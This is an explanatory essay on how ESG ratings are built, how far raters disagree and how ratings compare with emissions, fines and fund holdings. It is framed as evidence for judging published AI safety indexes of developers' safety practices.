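# What ESG ratings show about scoring AI developers on their safety practices

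## What ESG ratings are and what they claim to measure

An ESG rating is a score for a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. Private firms compile these scores from many indicators, such as carbon emissions, injury rates, anti-bribery policies and the make-up of the board, and sell them mainly to investors. One of the largest raters is MSCI, a New York company better known for its stock market indices. According to its product page, *ESG Ratings*, MSCI rates more than 17,000 issuers of shares and bonds.

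AI developers are now scored in a similar way. An AI safety index is a published grading of their safety practices, such as the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The grades are based on things like a developer's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Readers may mistake the grade for a verdict on whether the developer makes the world safer. Investors and the public have long been liable to make the same mistake about ESG ratings, which researchers have had two decades to check against emissions, fines and scandals. ESG ratings therefore offer some evidence on how far to trust AI safety indexes.

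### From ethical screening to financial data

The first customers for ESG research had moral objections to certain investments. Faith-based organisations had restricted their investments since the nineteenth century, and the Vietnam War and apartheid in South Africa later brought in politically active investors. These investors needed information about what companies did. *The Social Origins of ESG?* (Eccles, Lee and Stroehle) describes how EIRIS, a London research service, developed to supply it to churches, charities and campaign groups. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) dates the founding of EIRIS to 1983 but places it in France.

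KLD, named after its founders Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini, followed in Boston in 1988. It assessed the benefit or harm companies did to society in eight areas, including employee relations, military contracts, nuclear power and dealings with South Africa. It deliberately published no overall score, so clients had to decide for themselves how much a weapons contract should count against a good record with employees.

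A second firm, Innovest, started from a different belief, that environmental performance would be reflected in profits. Its founder, Matthew Kiernan, a former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, wanted a green counterpart to the credit rating agency Moody's. Innovest used the bond market's letter scale, from AAA to CCC, and ranked each company against others in its industry. The term "ESG" did not appear until 2004, in a United Nations report that a group of large financial institutions endorsed.

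The risk management company RiskMetrics bought both firms in 2009. MSCI bought RiskMetrics a year later and tried to combine the two approaches. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) records a version of the model that gave KLD's method 20% of the weight, which MSCI cut to zero in May 2011. According to Eccles and colleagues, Innovest's method won mainly because clients wanted assessments with a financial focus and because a method that skipped issues of little relevance to an industry was cheaper to extend to thousands of companies. Other financial data firms also invested in raters. Morningstar took 40% of Sustainalytics in 2017, and in 2019 Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM.

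Academics had made KLD one of their standard measures of corporate responsibility, and MSCI went on producing KLD-style data for them by mapping information from its other ratings onto KLD's old categories. Eccles and colleagues point out that scholars and investors have since used different data under the same general name. A finding about KLD scores therefore may not apply to the rating that a pension fund buys.

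### How a rater builds a grade

Raters differ in what they count and how much weight they give it, but their scores have a similar basic structure. Berg and colleagues reproduced the overall scores of six raters, with 79 to 99% accuracy, using simple weighted sums of category scores. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) shows the arithmetic in detail.

MSCI first chooses what to assess each company on from a list of 33 "key issues", such as carbon emissions, water stress, and health and safety. It assesses every company on the six governance issues and on two to seven environmental and social issues selected for its industry, generally those on which the industry's activities do the most damage.

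For each environmental or social risk, MSCI then works out two scores from 0 to 10. The exposure score measures how dangerous the company's line of business is, whatever the company does about it. Underground coal mines, for instance, kill an average of 0.45 workers per 1,000 employees and surface coal mines 0.13, so an underground operator starts with higher exposure on health and safety. The management score measures how well the company handles that danger. Analysts convert each indicator to a 0–10 scale, average the results, and subtract up to five points for controversies. A formula combines the two:

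key issue score = 7 − (the larger of exposure and 2, minus management)

MSCI limits the result to between 0 and 10. Suppose two mining companies both score 6 for management. If the first has an exposure of 9, its score is 7 − (9 − 6) = 4. If the second has an exposure of 5, its score is 7 − (5 − 6) = 8. A company in a more dangerous business needs better management to reach the same score, and at an exposure of 10, even a company with perfect management scores only 7.

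Each environmental or social issue then gets a weight, typically 5 to 30% of the total. An issue on which the industry does a lot of harm, and which could affect the company within two years, gets three times the weight of one that is minor and distant. Governance always gets at least 33%. The weighted average of the scores is a single number between 0 and 10.

MSCI then rescales the weighted average against the range of scores in the company's own industry and divides the rescaled range into seven equal bands, one for each letter grade. The same weighted average can therefore earn different grades in different industries. For example, in an industry whose benchmark scores run from 2 to 6, a company with a weighted average of 5.5 gets 8.75 out of 10, which falls in the AAA band. In an industry that runs from 4 to 8, the same 5.5 becomes 3.75, or BB. (The figures are invented, but the bands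 are MSCI's.) An oil company can hold a top grade because the grade compares it with other oil companies.

MSCI replaced this version of the model on 23 March 2026. The new version still combines indicators into an industry-adjusted letter grade, but it uses a standard method to score measured results, including health and safety figures, and weights each indicator separately. It also accounts for whether a controversy is ongoing and how directly the company was involved. *MSCI ESG Ratings 2026* (2026), from the software vendor Sunhat, reports that ratings change for about 37% of companies. If that is right, more than a third of the grades depended on methodological choices that MSCI has since revised.

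### What the indicators record

ESG ratings draw on very different kinds of information, as workplace safety shows. A Sustainalytics briefing (2022) described the safety record of Hyundai Glovis, a South Korean logistics company. The table sorts that record by type of indicator and adds an invented policy, target and controversy to cover the remaining types.

| Type of indicator | What it records | Example |
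|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | That the company publishes information, good or bad | It reports an injury rate |
| Policy | A written commitment | "Any worker may stop unsafe work" |
| Protocol | A procedure in operation | Safety management certified to the ISO 45001 standard; workers log site inspections by phone |
| Target | A result promised by a date | Halve injuries by 2030 |
| Outcome | A measured result | A lost-time injury rate of 0.33 in 2020, after a decline since 2016 |
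| Controversy | An alleged harm that has come to public notice | A fatal accident and a fine |

The lost-time injury rate is the number of injuries that keep people off work, relative to hours worked. Sustainalytics attributes the decline to the company's safety measures. That may be right, but a falling rate at one company is not enough to distinguish the effect of a phone app from that of, say, a change in the mix of work.

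Disclosures, policies, protocols and targets concern what an organisation reports, promises and has procedures for. A score based mostly on these is a practice score. Outcomes are results in the world. Controversies are an imperfect record of outcomes, because a rater learns only of harms that somebody reports.

How much of an ESG rating is based on outcomes varies by topic. *Occupational Health and Safety Indicators* (2025), by Shift, a non-profit centre on business and human rights, examined about 220 safety indicators from raters' products, reporting rules and professional standards. More than half counted incidents such as injuries and deaths. About 15% concerned policies and processes, 5% governance, and 10% recorded only whether the company mentioned safety in its public reports. Outcome indicators are probably so common for this topic because many countries legally require employers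 to log injuries. Across all topics, by contrast, MSCI's *ESG Ratings Process* (2022) counted only 20 metrics on performance, compared with 150 on policies and programmes and more than 100 on governance.

Counting metrics exaggerates the imbalance, because a rater can give a few of them a lot of weight. Under MSCI's 2024 method, environmental and social issues together could make up at most two-thirds of the rating. Management supplied about half of what each of those issues contributed, and exposure supplied the rest. Performance made up half of the management score on most issues. A company's own measured performance therefore determined roughly a sixth of its grade, leaving aside controversies. The 2026 model may have raised that share.

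When a company did not publish its injury rate, MSCI gave it 3 out of 10 on that indicator, which was below average but not the worst score. A company whose true record deserved a 1 therefore scored higher by not publishing it. MSCI was stricter on governance, where it treated an undisclosed policy as one that did not exist.

Outcomes are not always better evidence than practices. Shift notes that a rise in recorded injuries can mean that a workplace has become more dangerous, or that workers have become more willing to report. A mine with few minor injuries can still be at risk of a catastrophe, because deaths result from different chains of events than cuts and sprains do. Some practices do track results, but this has to be established for each one. Shift cites research finding that certification to standards such as ISO 45001 is associated with better safety on average, and it accepts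 certification as a credible proxy for performance. It does not extend this to supplier audits, where certificates have been a poor guide to how companies treat people.

### Risk to the company or effect on the world

When a chemical plant discharges waste into a river, an investor may ask what the discharge could cost the company in fines, lawsuits or lost customers, while a person living downstream will ask what it does to the water. Accountants discuss this difference in terms of materiality, meaning what is important enough to report. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which writes reporting standards for investors, treats an issue as material if it is relevant to the firm's financial performance. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards serve a wider public, treats an issue as material if it reflects the organisation's significant effects on the economy, the environment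 and society.

The two questions have the same answer where the law makes polluters pay for all the damage they cause. Elsewhere, a company can do great harm at little risk to itself.

MSCI (2026) describes its rating as an opinion on how companies manage "financially relevant" risks and opportunities, which it defines as environmental, social or governance issues that may bring the company financial losses or benefits. Sustainalytics likewise describes its rating as a measure of unmanaged risk, with a focus on the issues that most threaten a company's economic value. *ESG ratings* (Axenrod, Hossfeld and colleagues, 2024) compares the stated aims of several raters. Some promise lower risk, some promise better returns, and at least one, ISS ESG, includes a company's impact as well as its risks.

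MSCI's rating treats a company's effects on the world as a possible source of cost to the company. MSCI chooses and weights the issues it examines partly by how much harm the industry does. It also grades controversies by how serious and widespread the alleged harm is, then considers whether the case points to a structural problem that could cost the company money later. Under the 2024 method, a "very severe" case took five points off the management score if the problem was structural and three if it was not. A committee could leave a case out if the company had dealt with it and further risk seemed unlikely. Two accidents that hurt the same number of people could therefore affect a rating differently. MSCI has stated that an ESG rating "is not a climate metric", and it sells a separate assessment of controversies to clients who want to know about the harm itself.

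Large institutional buyers probably understand, for the most part, that ESG ratings concern the world's effect on the company. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 55% of respondents named ESG ratings as a source for judging a company's ESG performance, more than named any other source except direct contact with companies. They add that most large investors have their own analysts and treat a rating as one input among many, while investors without such staff rely on it more. An interviewee in Banker on Wheels' *ESG Ratings Uncovered*, an article on a personal finance blog, said that ordinary investors have no idea that the ratings concern the world's effect on the company. One interview is weak evidence, but the misreading is easy to make because neither the grade "AAA" nor the word "environmental" indicates that the ratings are about shareholders' money. The same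 article quotes MSCI's warning that its ratings are not a general measure of corporate "goodness".

### Reliability, validity and net effect

Judging these scores requires a few statistical terms. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1, the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and at −1, one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. At 0, a straight line fitted to the scores doesn't help predict one from the other.

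Reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same company the same score. In March 2024 the carmaker BMW listed four sustainability ratings on its website: AA from MSCI, a place on the "A-list" of the environmental disclosure organisation CDP, C+ from ISS ESG and 24.8 from Sustainalytics. Axenrod and colleagues worked out that these placed BMW anywhere from the best class to the middle of the scale. BMW also listed credit ratings from S&P and Moody's, which both put it in the same risk class. This contrast is typical, as ESG ratings correlate at 0.54 on average in the sample that Berg and colleagues studied, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

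A score is valid to the extent that it tracks what its reader takes it to measure. Raters can agree and still be wrong; if two of them judged logistics companies only by their published safety policies, they might produce identical rankings that were unrelated to injuries. Validity also depends on the reader's question, so a rating may be a fair guide to financial risk but a poor guide to pollution. Credit ratings are simple to check because a borrower either defaults or does not. Kumar and colleagues observe that ESG ratings have no single result to check them against, which they regard as a feature of the product rather than a defect. Anyone who tests an ESG rating must therefore first choose an outcome, such as tonnes emitted or fines paid, and defend that choice.

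A company's net effect is the difference between the world with the company in it and the world without it, including its influence on others. Even a valid measure of outcomes may not capture this. Suppose a haulage company with a low injury rate doubles its business. Fewer people get hurt if it takes the work from more dangerous competitors, but more get hurt if the extra freight would otherwise never have moved. The company's injury rate is the same in both cases. Its net effect also depends on how competitors respond, since they may copy its inspections or cut corners on safety to win back customers with lower prices.

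## Comparing the raters with one another

Reliability is easier to study than validity or net effect because a researcher needs only the scores, not a measure of what companies do to the world. *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (Chatterji, Durand and colleagues, 2016) gave early evidence that raters disagree widely about the same company. According to Berg and colleagues, the study found that raters disagreed because they chose different things to measure and because their results were inconsistent when they tried to measure the same thing.

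If raters only chose different things to measure, clearer labels would solve the problem, because buyers could pick a rater that covers what they care about. Labels would not help if two raters both claimed to measure labour practices and reached opposite conclusions. Chatterji and colleagues had only a small part of the data behind the ratings, so they could not determine how much each cause contributed to the disagreement. Berg and colleagues obtained the complete set of 709 indicators from six raters and estimated this.

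### How far apart the scores are

The six raters were KLD, MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Moody's ESG (formerly Vigeo-Eiris) and Refinitiv, a financial data company. In 2014, the study's main year, they had 924 companies in common. Berg and colleagues calculated an overall score from KLD's data by subtracting each company's weaknesses from its strengths, the usual academic practice. They then put all the scores on one scale by giving each rater's scores an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

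Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Sustainalytics and Moody's agreed most closely, while KLD and MSCI agreed least with the others. The table shows average correlations for overall scores, for environmental, social and governance scores, and for some narrower topics. A few of the topic figures come from a 2020 draft by Berg and colleagues.

| What the raters scored | Average correlation |
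|---|---|
| Overall ESG | 0.54 |
| Environmental | 0.53 |
| Social | 0.42 |
| Governance | 0.30 |
| Membership of the UN Global Compact | 0.92 |
| Separate chair and chief executive | 0.59 |
| Environmental policy | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.38 |
| Water | 0.36 |
| Health and safety | 0.30 |
| Taxes | 0.04 |

Raters agreed most on whether a company belongs to the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Membership is public record. Whether one person both chairs the board and runs the company is also public record, yet the correlation between raters on that question was only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores were negatively correlated.

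Correlations compare only two raters at a time, so the study used Krippendorff's alpha to summarise agreement among all six. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. By the usual convention, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.8 and should not draw even tentative conclusions below 0.667. The six ESG raters had an alpha of 0.55.

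Only 15 companies were in the top fifth for all six raters, according to Berg and colleagues, although a fifth of the sample is about 184 companies. Another 23 were in the bottom fifth for all six. Six raters who scored at random would almost certainly have had no company in common at either end, so the ratings do contain some shared information. The raters agreed closely that Heineken was good and that Apple was middling, but they disagreed widely about Intel, AT&T and Philip Morris. Neither industry nor region explained which companies they disagreed about.

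The choice of companies could have made agreement look worse than it was. The 924 companies that all six raters covered had better scores than the rest, and correlations tend to be lower among companies that are more alike. But the results were similar when the study compared each pair of raters on all the companies that both covered. *ESG Rating Disagreement*, a separate study of six providers, found broadly similar correlations for large American companies from 2013 to 2017.

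### Where the disagreement comes from

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one rater counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when two raters assess the same thing with different indicators, such as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases. Weight divergence arises when they give the same thing different importance in the overall score.

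Separating these parts required a common list of topics, because the raters organised their data in incompatible ways. Moody's had 38 indicators and Refinitiv had 282. The researchers created a category whenever indicators from at least two raters were meant to describe the same thing, which produced 64 categories. Only ten of these, including water, health and safety, and executive pay, had indicators from all six raters. Each indicator that matched none from another rater got its own category.

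For every company, the researchers averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then used regression, a method for finding the formula that best predicts one quantity from others, to estimate the weight that each rater gave each category. Their model of a rating is a weighted sum:

rating = sum over all categories of (weight × category score)

The difference between the ratings that A and B give a company then splits into three amounts:

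difference = scope part + measurement part + weight part

scope part = (weight × score, summed over categories only A covers) − (weight × score, summed over categories only B covers)

measurement part = sum over shared categories of common weight × (A's score − B's score)

weight part = sum over shared categories of A's score × (A's weight − common weight) − B's score × (B's weight − common weight)

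The common weights are the single set that best fits both raters' scores at once. When these weights replace each rater's own, any remaining difference on the shared categories must come from the category scores.

Suppose two raters assess a logistics company. Rater A judges workplace safety by whether the company has a certified safety system, and emissions by its reduction target. Rater B judges them by the injury rate and the tonnes emitted. Only Rater A covers lobbying. The figures below are invented, and a score of 0 is average.

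| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Emissions | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | 2 | 0.2 | not covered | none | none |

Rater A's overall rating is (0.6 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 2) = 1.1. Rater B's is (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × −0.5) = −0.3. The difference of 1.4 breaks down as follows:

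- Scope: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.
- Measurement: 0.5 × (1 − 0) + 0.4 × (0.5 − (−0.5)) = 0.9.
- Weight: A's shared categories contribute 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0. B's contribute 0 × (0.4 − 0.5) + (−0.5) × (0.6 − 0.4) = −0.1. The weight part is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1.

If the raters agreed on weights, the gap would shrink by only 0.1. Most of the gap exists because A looks at plans and procedures while B looks at results.

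The 2020 draft gives the example of Barrick Gold, a mining company that Refinitiv rated at 0.52 and KLD at −1.10. Berg and colleagues attributed 0.41 of the gap of about 1.6 to scope, 0.77 to measurement and 0.42 to weight. The raters' different assessments of executive pay alone accounted for about a third of the gap.

To get from single companies to an overall result, the published study looked at how the difference between two raters varies across all 924 companies. The share of each part is:

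share = covariance of that part with the total difference ÷ variance of the total difference

Variance measures how spread out a quantity's values are, and covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The three shares add up to 100%, though a share can be negative if it tends to offset the others. On average across the fifteen pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%.

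MSCI strongly affects these averages. Its exposure scores have no equivalent at the other raters, so the study counted them as a difference in scope, though Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they work more like weights that vary by company. Across the ten pairs that exclude MSCI, the study's figures average 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight.

The results also depend on the method of calculation. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 26 broader categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, measurement's contribution rose to 60%. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight contributed little every time, which is surprising given how different the weights were. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's were diversity, environmental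 policy and labour practices.

Berg and colleagues may overstate their case when they conclude that raters have "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data". In the invented example, both raters could have every fact right, since a company can have a certified safety system and an average injury rate. Berg and colleagues could not match indicators exactly, because most raters do not share raw data. If they had required identical indicators, no two raters would have had any in common, and all the divergence would have counted as scope. Some of what they call measurement divergence therefore reflects a choice about which aspect of safety or emissions to look at. The low correlation on whether a company has a separate chair is better evidence of disagreement about facts, though raters may also differ over how to treat, say, a chair who used to be chief executive.

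### How an overall impression colours the parts

Measurement divergence also follows a pattern. A rater that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect.

A company might deserve high scores in every category because it is well run, so the researchers had to separate its general quality from one rater's opinion of it. In the categories that all the raters covered, they measured how much of the variation in scores different kinds of information could explain.

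| Information in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which company it is | 22% |
| Company, and which rater is scoring it | 38% |
| Company, and which category it is | 47% |
| Company, category and rater | 62% |

The first row captures the raters' shared overall view of each company. If every rater considered Heineken well run, that row would reflect it. Adding each rater's separate view of each company explains another 15 or 16% of the variation, depending on whether the model already includes the category. This increase is the rater effect.

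The effect is stronger at some raters than at others. In the draft, Berg and colleagues tried to reproduce each rater's overall ratings from a tenth of its categories. They could reproduce 75% of the variation in S&P Global's ratings but only 13% in MSCI's. If a few categories predict the rest, a list of dozens contains less separate information than its length suggests.

The study did not establish the cause but offers two possible explanations. The first is that raters often assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company may judge its human rights record more kindly. The second, which S&P Global gave the researchers, is that some raters won't give a company a good score on a topic if it leaves the related question on a questionnaire blank. A company that skips one question probably skips others, and so gets low scores on unrelated topics regardless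 of its conduct. Training analysts to be more objective would help with favouritism but wouldn't change the low scores caused by blank answers.

The rater effect also makes the common remedy of averaging several scores less effective. If one rater's errors are all in the same direction, averaging that rater's scores across categories will not cancel them. Averaging across raters works better, provided they formed their impressions independently. If they all give higher scores to companies that fill in forms, those companies' average scores will be inflated too.

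### Why more disclosure can increase disagreement

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, a 2019 working paper published in a journal in 2022, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found that ESG raters disagree more when companies publish more. With credit ratings and analysts' profit forecasts, more disclosure leads to more agreement.

One study compared scores from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, and measured disclosure with a score from the financial data company Bloomberg. Raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The result held when the study followed the same company over time, which rules out explanations based on fixed characteristics such as its home country.

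Something else, such as a scandal or a merger, might still lead a company to disclose more and also make it harder to rate. The researchers therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory. They compared how much disagreement about the affected companies changed with how much it changed for companies elsewhere over the same period. Disagreement rose more where the rules had been introduced. Because individual companies did not choose when the rules took effect, this is much better evidence that disclosure itself caused the increase.

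As an explanation, Christensen and colleagues propose that raters use similar rules of thumb when they have no data. If most companies in an industry report on an issue, a rater takes silence as a bad sign, and if few do, it assumes the company is average. MSCI's standard 3 out of 10 for a missing injury rate is one such rule. Once a company publishes its rate, each rater has to decide whether it is good, and the raters have no settled standard for this.

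According to this explanation, raters agree about secretive companies partly because they make similar guesses. The extra disagreement after a company discloses information may be a sign that raters have begun to use real information.

Disclosure increased disagreement mainly on environmental and social scores. Christensen and colleagues suggest that governance differed because decades of governance codes have produced a shared view of what is good. The figures from Berg and colleagues do not fully support this explanation, since their six raters agreed least on governance. Raters still disagree about governance, even if disclosure adds little to that disagreement.

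In an article on the research, Christensen and colleagues distinguish inputs, such as having a diversity policy, from outcomes, such as the percentage of employees who are women. Raters disagreed more about outcomes than about inputs, and disclosure increased disagreement most for outcomes. Two raters can easily agree that a policy exists but may disagree about whether 35% women is a good result for a mining company.

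A rater under pressure to agree with its competitors therefore has an incentive to score policies and ignore results. The scores would become more reliable, but readers would learn less from them about what companies had achieved. Christensen and colleagues warn that raters may shift towards inputs such as policies, which would make the ratings less useful for holding companies to account.

### The case for ratings that disagree

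Researchers who documented the disagreement also defend ESG ratings in *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023), arguing that investors should neither abandon them nor force them all into one standard.

Part of Berg and colleagues' case is that people want different things from a rating. One investor cares most about climate change and another about discrimination, and no set of weights can be right for both. They support this with a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter ranks climate above labour above corruption, a second ranks labour above corruption above climate, and a third ranks corruption above climate above labour. Majorities then prefer climate to labour, labour to corruption, and corruption to climate, so the group has no consistent order of priorities for a standard rating to adopt. Raters may also have different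 purposes, as *ESG Reporting Divergence* suggests too.

Raters with different values can reasonably differ in scope and weight, but those differences explain only a limited part of the disagreement. In the 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues recalculated the ratings as if all the raters covered the same categories and gave them the same weights. The average correlation rose only from 0.54 to 0.63, after an adjustment for the narrower spread of the new scores. A rater's purpose can also affect how it measures a category. A rater interested in future fines, for example, might reasonably prefer to measure safety procedures rather than last year's injuries. Even so, a reader who sees two scores for "health and safety" has no way to tell that they measure different things.

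In the ESG raters' defence, it would also be unfair to expect them to agree as closely as credit raters do. Credit raters have defaults to predict, and they work from accounts that companies have prepared under standards developed over a century, while much of the data that ESG raters use is voluntary. Berg and colleagues offered their correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings only as an illustration, and obtained it by turning letter grades into whole numbers. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.92. Either figure is much higher than the correlation for ESG ratings.

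But the lack of an equivalent to credit default is also a reason to trust ESG ratings less, because no later event shows which rater was right. Some parts of a rating do have results that can be checked, such as injuries and emissions, and raters have less excuse for disagreeing about those.

The most interesting argument is that the ratings share a signal which the noise obscures. Berg and colleagues treat each score as a mixture:

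observed score = true ESG performance + noise

Noise makes a score look less related to other things than true performance is. If the noise is random, the slope that a researcher measures between scores and stock returns is too small:

measured slope = true slope × share of the score's variation that is signal

To correct for this, they replaced one rater's score with a prediction based on the scores of up to seven others. If each rater's noise is independent of the rest, the prediction keeps what the raters have in common and discards what is particular to one. The estimated relationship with stock returns more than doubled and became statistically significant. They estimated that noise makes up more than 60% of the total score. If that is a share of the variation, it is consistent with the larger estimate. With 60% noise, the measured slope would be 0.4 times the true one, and correcting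 it would multiply it by 2.5.

So the ratings share something that has some relationship to returns, but it may not be ESG performance. The method treats anything the raters share as signal, including shared mistakes. If they all give higher scores to companies with large reporting departments, the correction will preserve that bias and remove only each rater's quirks. Stock returns are also an odd test of conduct, since a company can profit from harm that it doesn't pay for, and investors could push up the prices of highly rated shares by buying them. The study controlled for industry and many financial characteristics, but it did not compare the corrected scores with pollution or injuries.

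There is also evidence that the disagreement is not mostly random. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) reports that raters agree less about industry averages than about individual companies. If the disagreement were mostly random error about individual companies, averaging the scores across an industry should cancel much of it, and raters should agree more. Part of the reason may be that some raters, such as MSCI, grade companies against their own industry, which removes most of the differences between industries, while other raters do not. Averaging would not remove that systematic difference in method.

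Berg and colleagues recommend standardizing companies' disclosures rather than the ratings. They expect raters to keep disagreeing, but about opinions rather than facts. The findings on mandatory disclosure suggest that getting companies to publish more won't be enough to achieve this. The rules would also have to specify how to calculate measures such as injury rates, and raters would need benchmarks for judging them.

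### Why agreement would not prove validity

Disagreement does set a limit on how valid the ratings can be. Suppose two raters have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of v with the same true outcome. The mathematics of correlation requires that:

r ≥ 2v² − 1

At the average correlation of 0.54, v can be at most about 0.88, so two typical raters cannot both be near-perfect measures of the same thing. One of them might be if the other is worse, but the correlation does not show which one.

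The formula gives no such guarantee in the other direction. If r is 1, v can be anything from 0 to 1, or even negative.

Raters can agree for reasons that have little to do with being right. They may use the same data. In the 2020 draft, for example, KLD and MSCI had the most similar category scores of any pair, at 0.69, and both products came from MSCI. Raters may also fill gaps in the data with the same assumption, or concentrate on simple facts such as membership of the Global Compact, which shows that a company has made a pledge but not whether it has kept it.

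They may also leave an important result out of the overall score. Three of the six raters recorded environmental fines, and Berg and colleagues estimated that fines had zero weight in all three ratings. The estimate is not exact, because the method sets any negative weight to zero and cannot fully separate categories that move together. But it suggests that whether these raters agreed about fines had almost no effect on how well their overall ratings matched.

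Credit ratings have this problem even though they can be checked against defaults. Berg and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that credit rating agencies departed from their own models when rating collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans or other debts, and that the ratings were too optimistic. Agencies that are too optimistic in the same way still agree with one another, and investors may not discover the error until the borrowers default.

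## Comparing ratings with emissions, violations and scandals

To check whether raters are right about a company, researchers need records that the raters did not compile, such as government data on toxic releases, regulators' fines and independent estimates of carbon emissions. Some studies test whether a score reflects what a company has already done, and others test whether it predicts what the company will do next. Because heavy polluters tend to stay heavy polluters, a rater could do fairly well on both tests by copying the public record. It is harder to determine whether a rating adds anything to that record.

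### Pollution and fines at companies that KLD rated

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel ran one of the first tests of this kind in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009). They studied 588 American companies that KLD rated at least once between 1991 and 2003. For each company, they collected the pounds of toxic chemicals it reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), its penalties under nine federal laws, and any major oil or chemical spills. The figures below come from their 2007 working paper.

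KLD gave each company yes-or-no marks on seven environmental "concerns", such as substantial emissions, and seven "strengths", such as a strong pollution prevention programme. The concerns reflected past conduct fairly well. If a company's past emissions were one standard deviation above average, KLD was about 10 percentage points more likely to mark it down for substantial emissions. But KLD missed many of the worst cases. It marked down 81% of the 31 companies with the highest total emissions for substantial emissions, but only 53% of the 32 with the highest emissions relative to sales.

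To test whether KLD's ratings predicted outcomes, the researchers compared companies of similar size in the same industry, using outcomes from two years after the rating. For toxic emissions, they used figures from the year of the rating because the government took two years to publish them. They then repeated the analysis with each company's earlier record included. The table shows the difference in outcomes associated with one additional concern.

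| Outcome | Average company | One more concern | One more concern, given the same earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | – | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The last column better shows what KLD added. Most of the link with emissions disappears after accounting for earlier emissions, but some of it remains, so KLD's analysts seem to have noticed something that past figures did not contain. A company's size, industry and past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in its emissions, and adding all 14 of KLD's marks raised this only to 83.2%. With KLD's marks in place of past emissions, the figure was 74.5%, so an investor who wanted to predict pollution would have done better with public data than with KLD's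 rating.

The strengths, taken together, did not predict any of these outcomes. Companies with the mark for pollution prevention had slightly better records afterwards, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Companies with the mark for beneficial products had higher toxic emissions, more penalties and more spills. A factory that makes environmentally useful goods can still pollute. The strengths may have predicted achievements that the study did not measure, such as new green technology.

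Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns. Academics usually subtracted one count from the other, which combined marks that helped somewhat to predict future harm with marks that barely helped.

### What ESG funds own

Many investment funds that call themselves ESG funds use ratings to choose shares, so their holdings provide another test. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, compared 147 American ESG funds with 2,428 other funds from 2010 to 2018. They took legal violations from Violation Tracker, a database of federal enforcement cases, and emissions from the data company Trucost. They compared each ESG fund only with funds that the same asset manager ran in the same year, and controlled for the fund's age, size, returns and the share of its money in technology, fossil fuels and "sin" industries such as tobacco.

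| Share of a fund's holdings in companies that, that year, | Average fund | ESG funds, compared with the same manager's other funds |
|---|---|---|
| committed any federal violation | 50.5% | 2.6 points higher |
| committed a labour violation | 36.9% | 3.8 points higher |
| committed an environmental violation | 15.1% | No significant difference |
| committed a consumer protection violation | 13.1% | 2.3 points lower |
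| disclosed their direct carbon emissions | 62.6% | 9.3 points higher |

The companies that the ESG funds held did worse on labour violations, which mostly concerned workplace safety and pay, and better on consumer protection. Environmental violations were about equally common, but these companies' average fines for them were roughly twice as high.

One objection is that the funds may have promised only to manage financial risk. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds and found that 22 presented ESG issues as reasons to choose or avoid a share without mentioning financial consequences. But the objection is stronger when applied to the ratings themselves. The median labour fine was under $20,000, which is trivial to a large company's shareholders, so a rater who measures financial risk could reasonably ignore it even though it should matter to a reader who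 cares about the workers.

The carbon results are more mixed than the study's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, ESG funds hold companies with higher emissions intensity, which is emissions divided by revenue. In the detailed results, intensity was about 14% higher for indirect emissions from companies' suppliers and customers. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant difference for direct emissions from companies' own operations or for emissions from the energy they buy.

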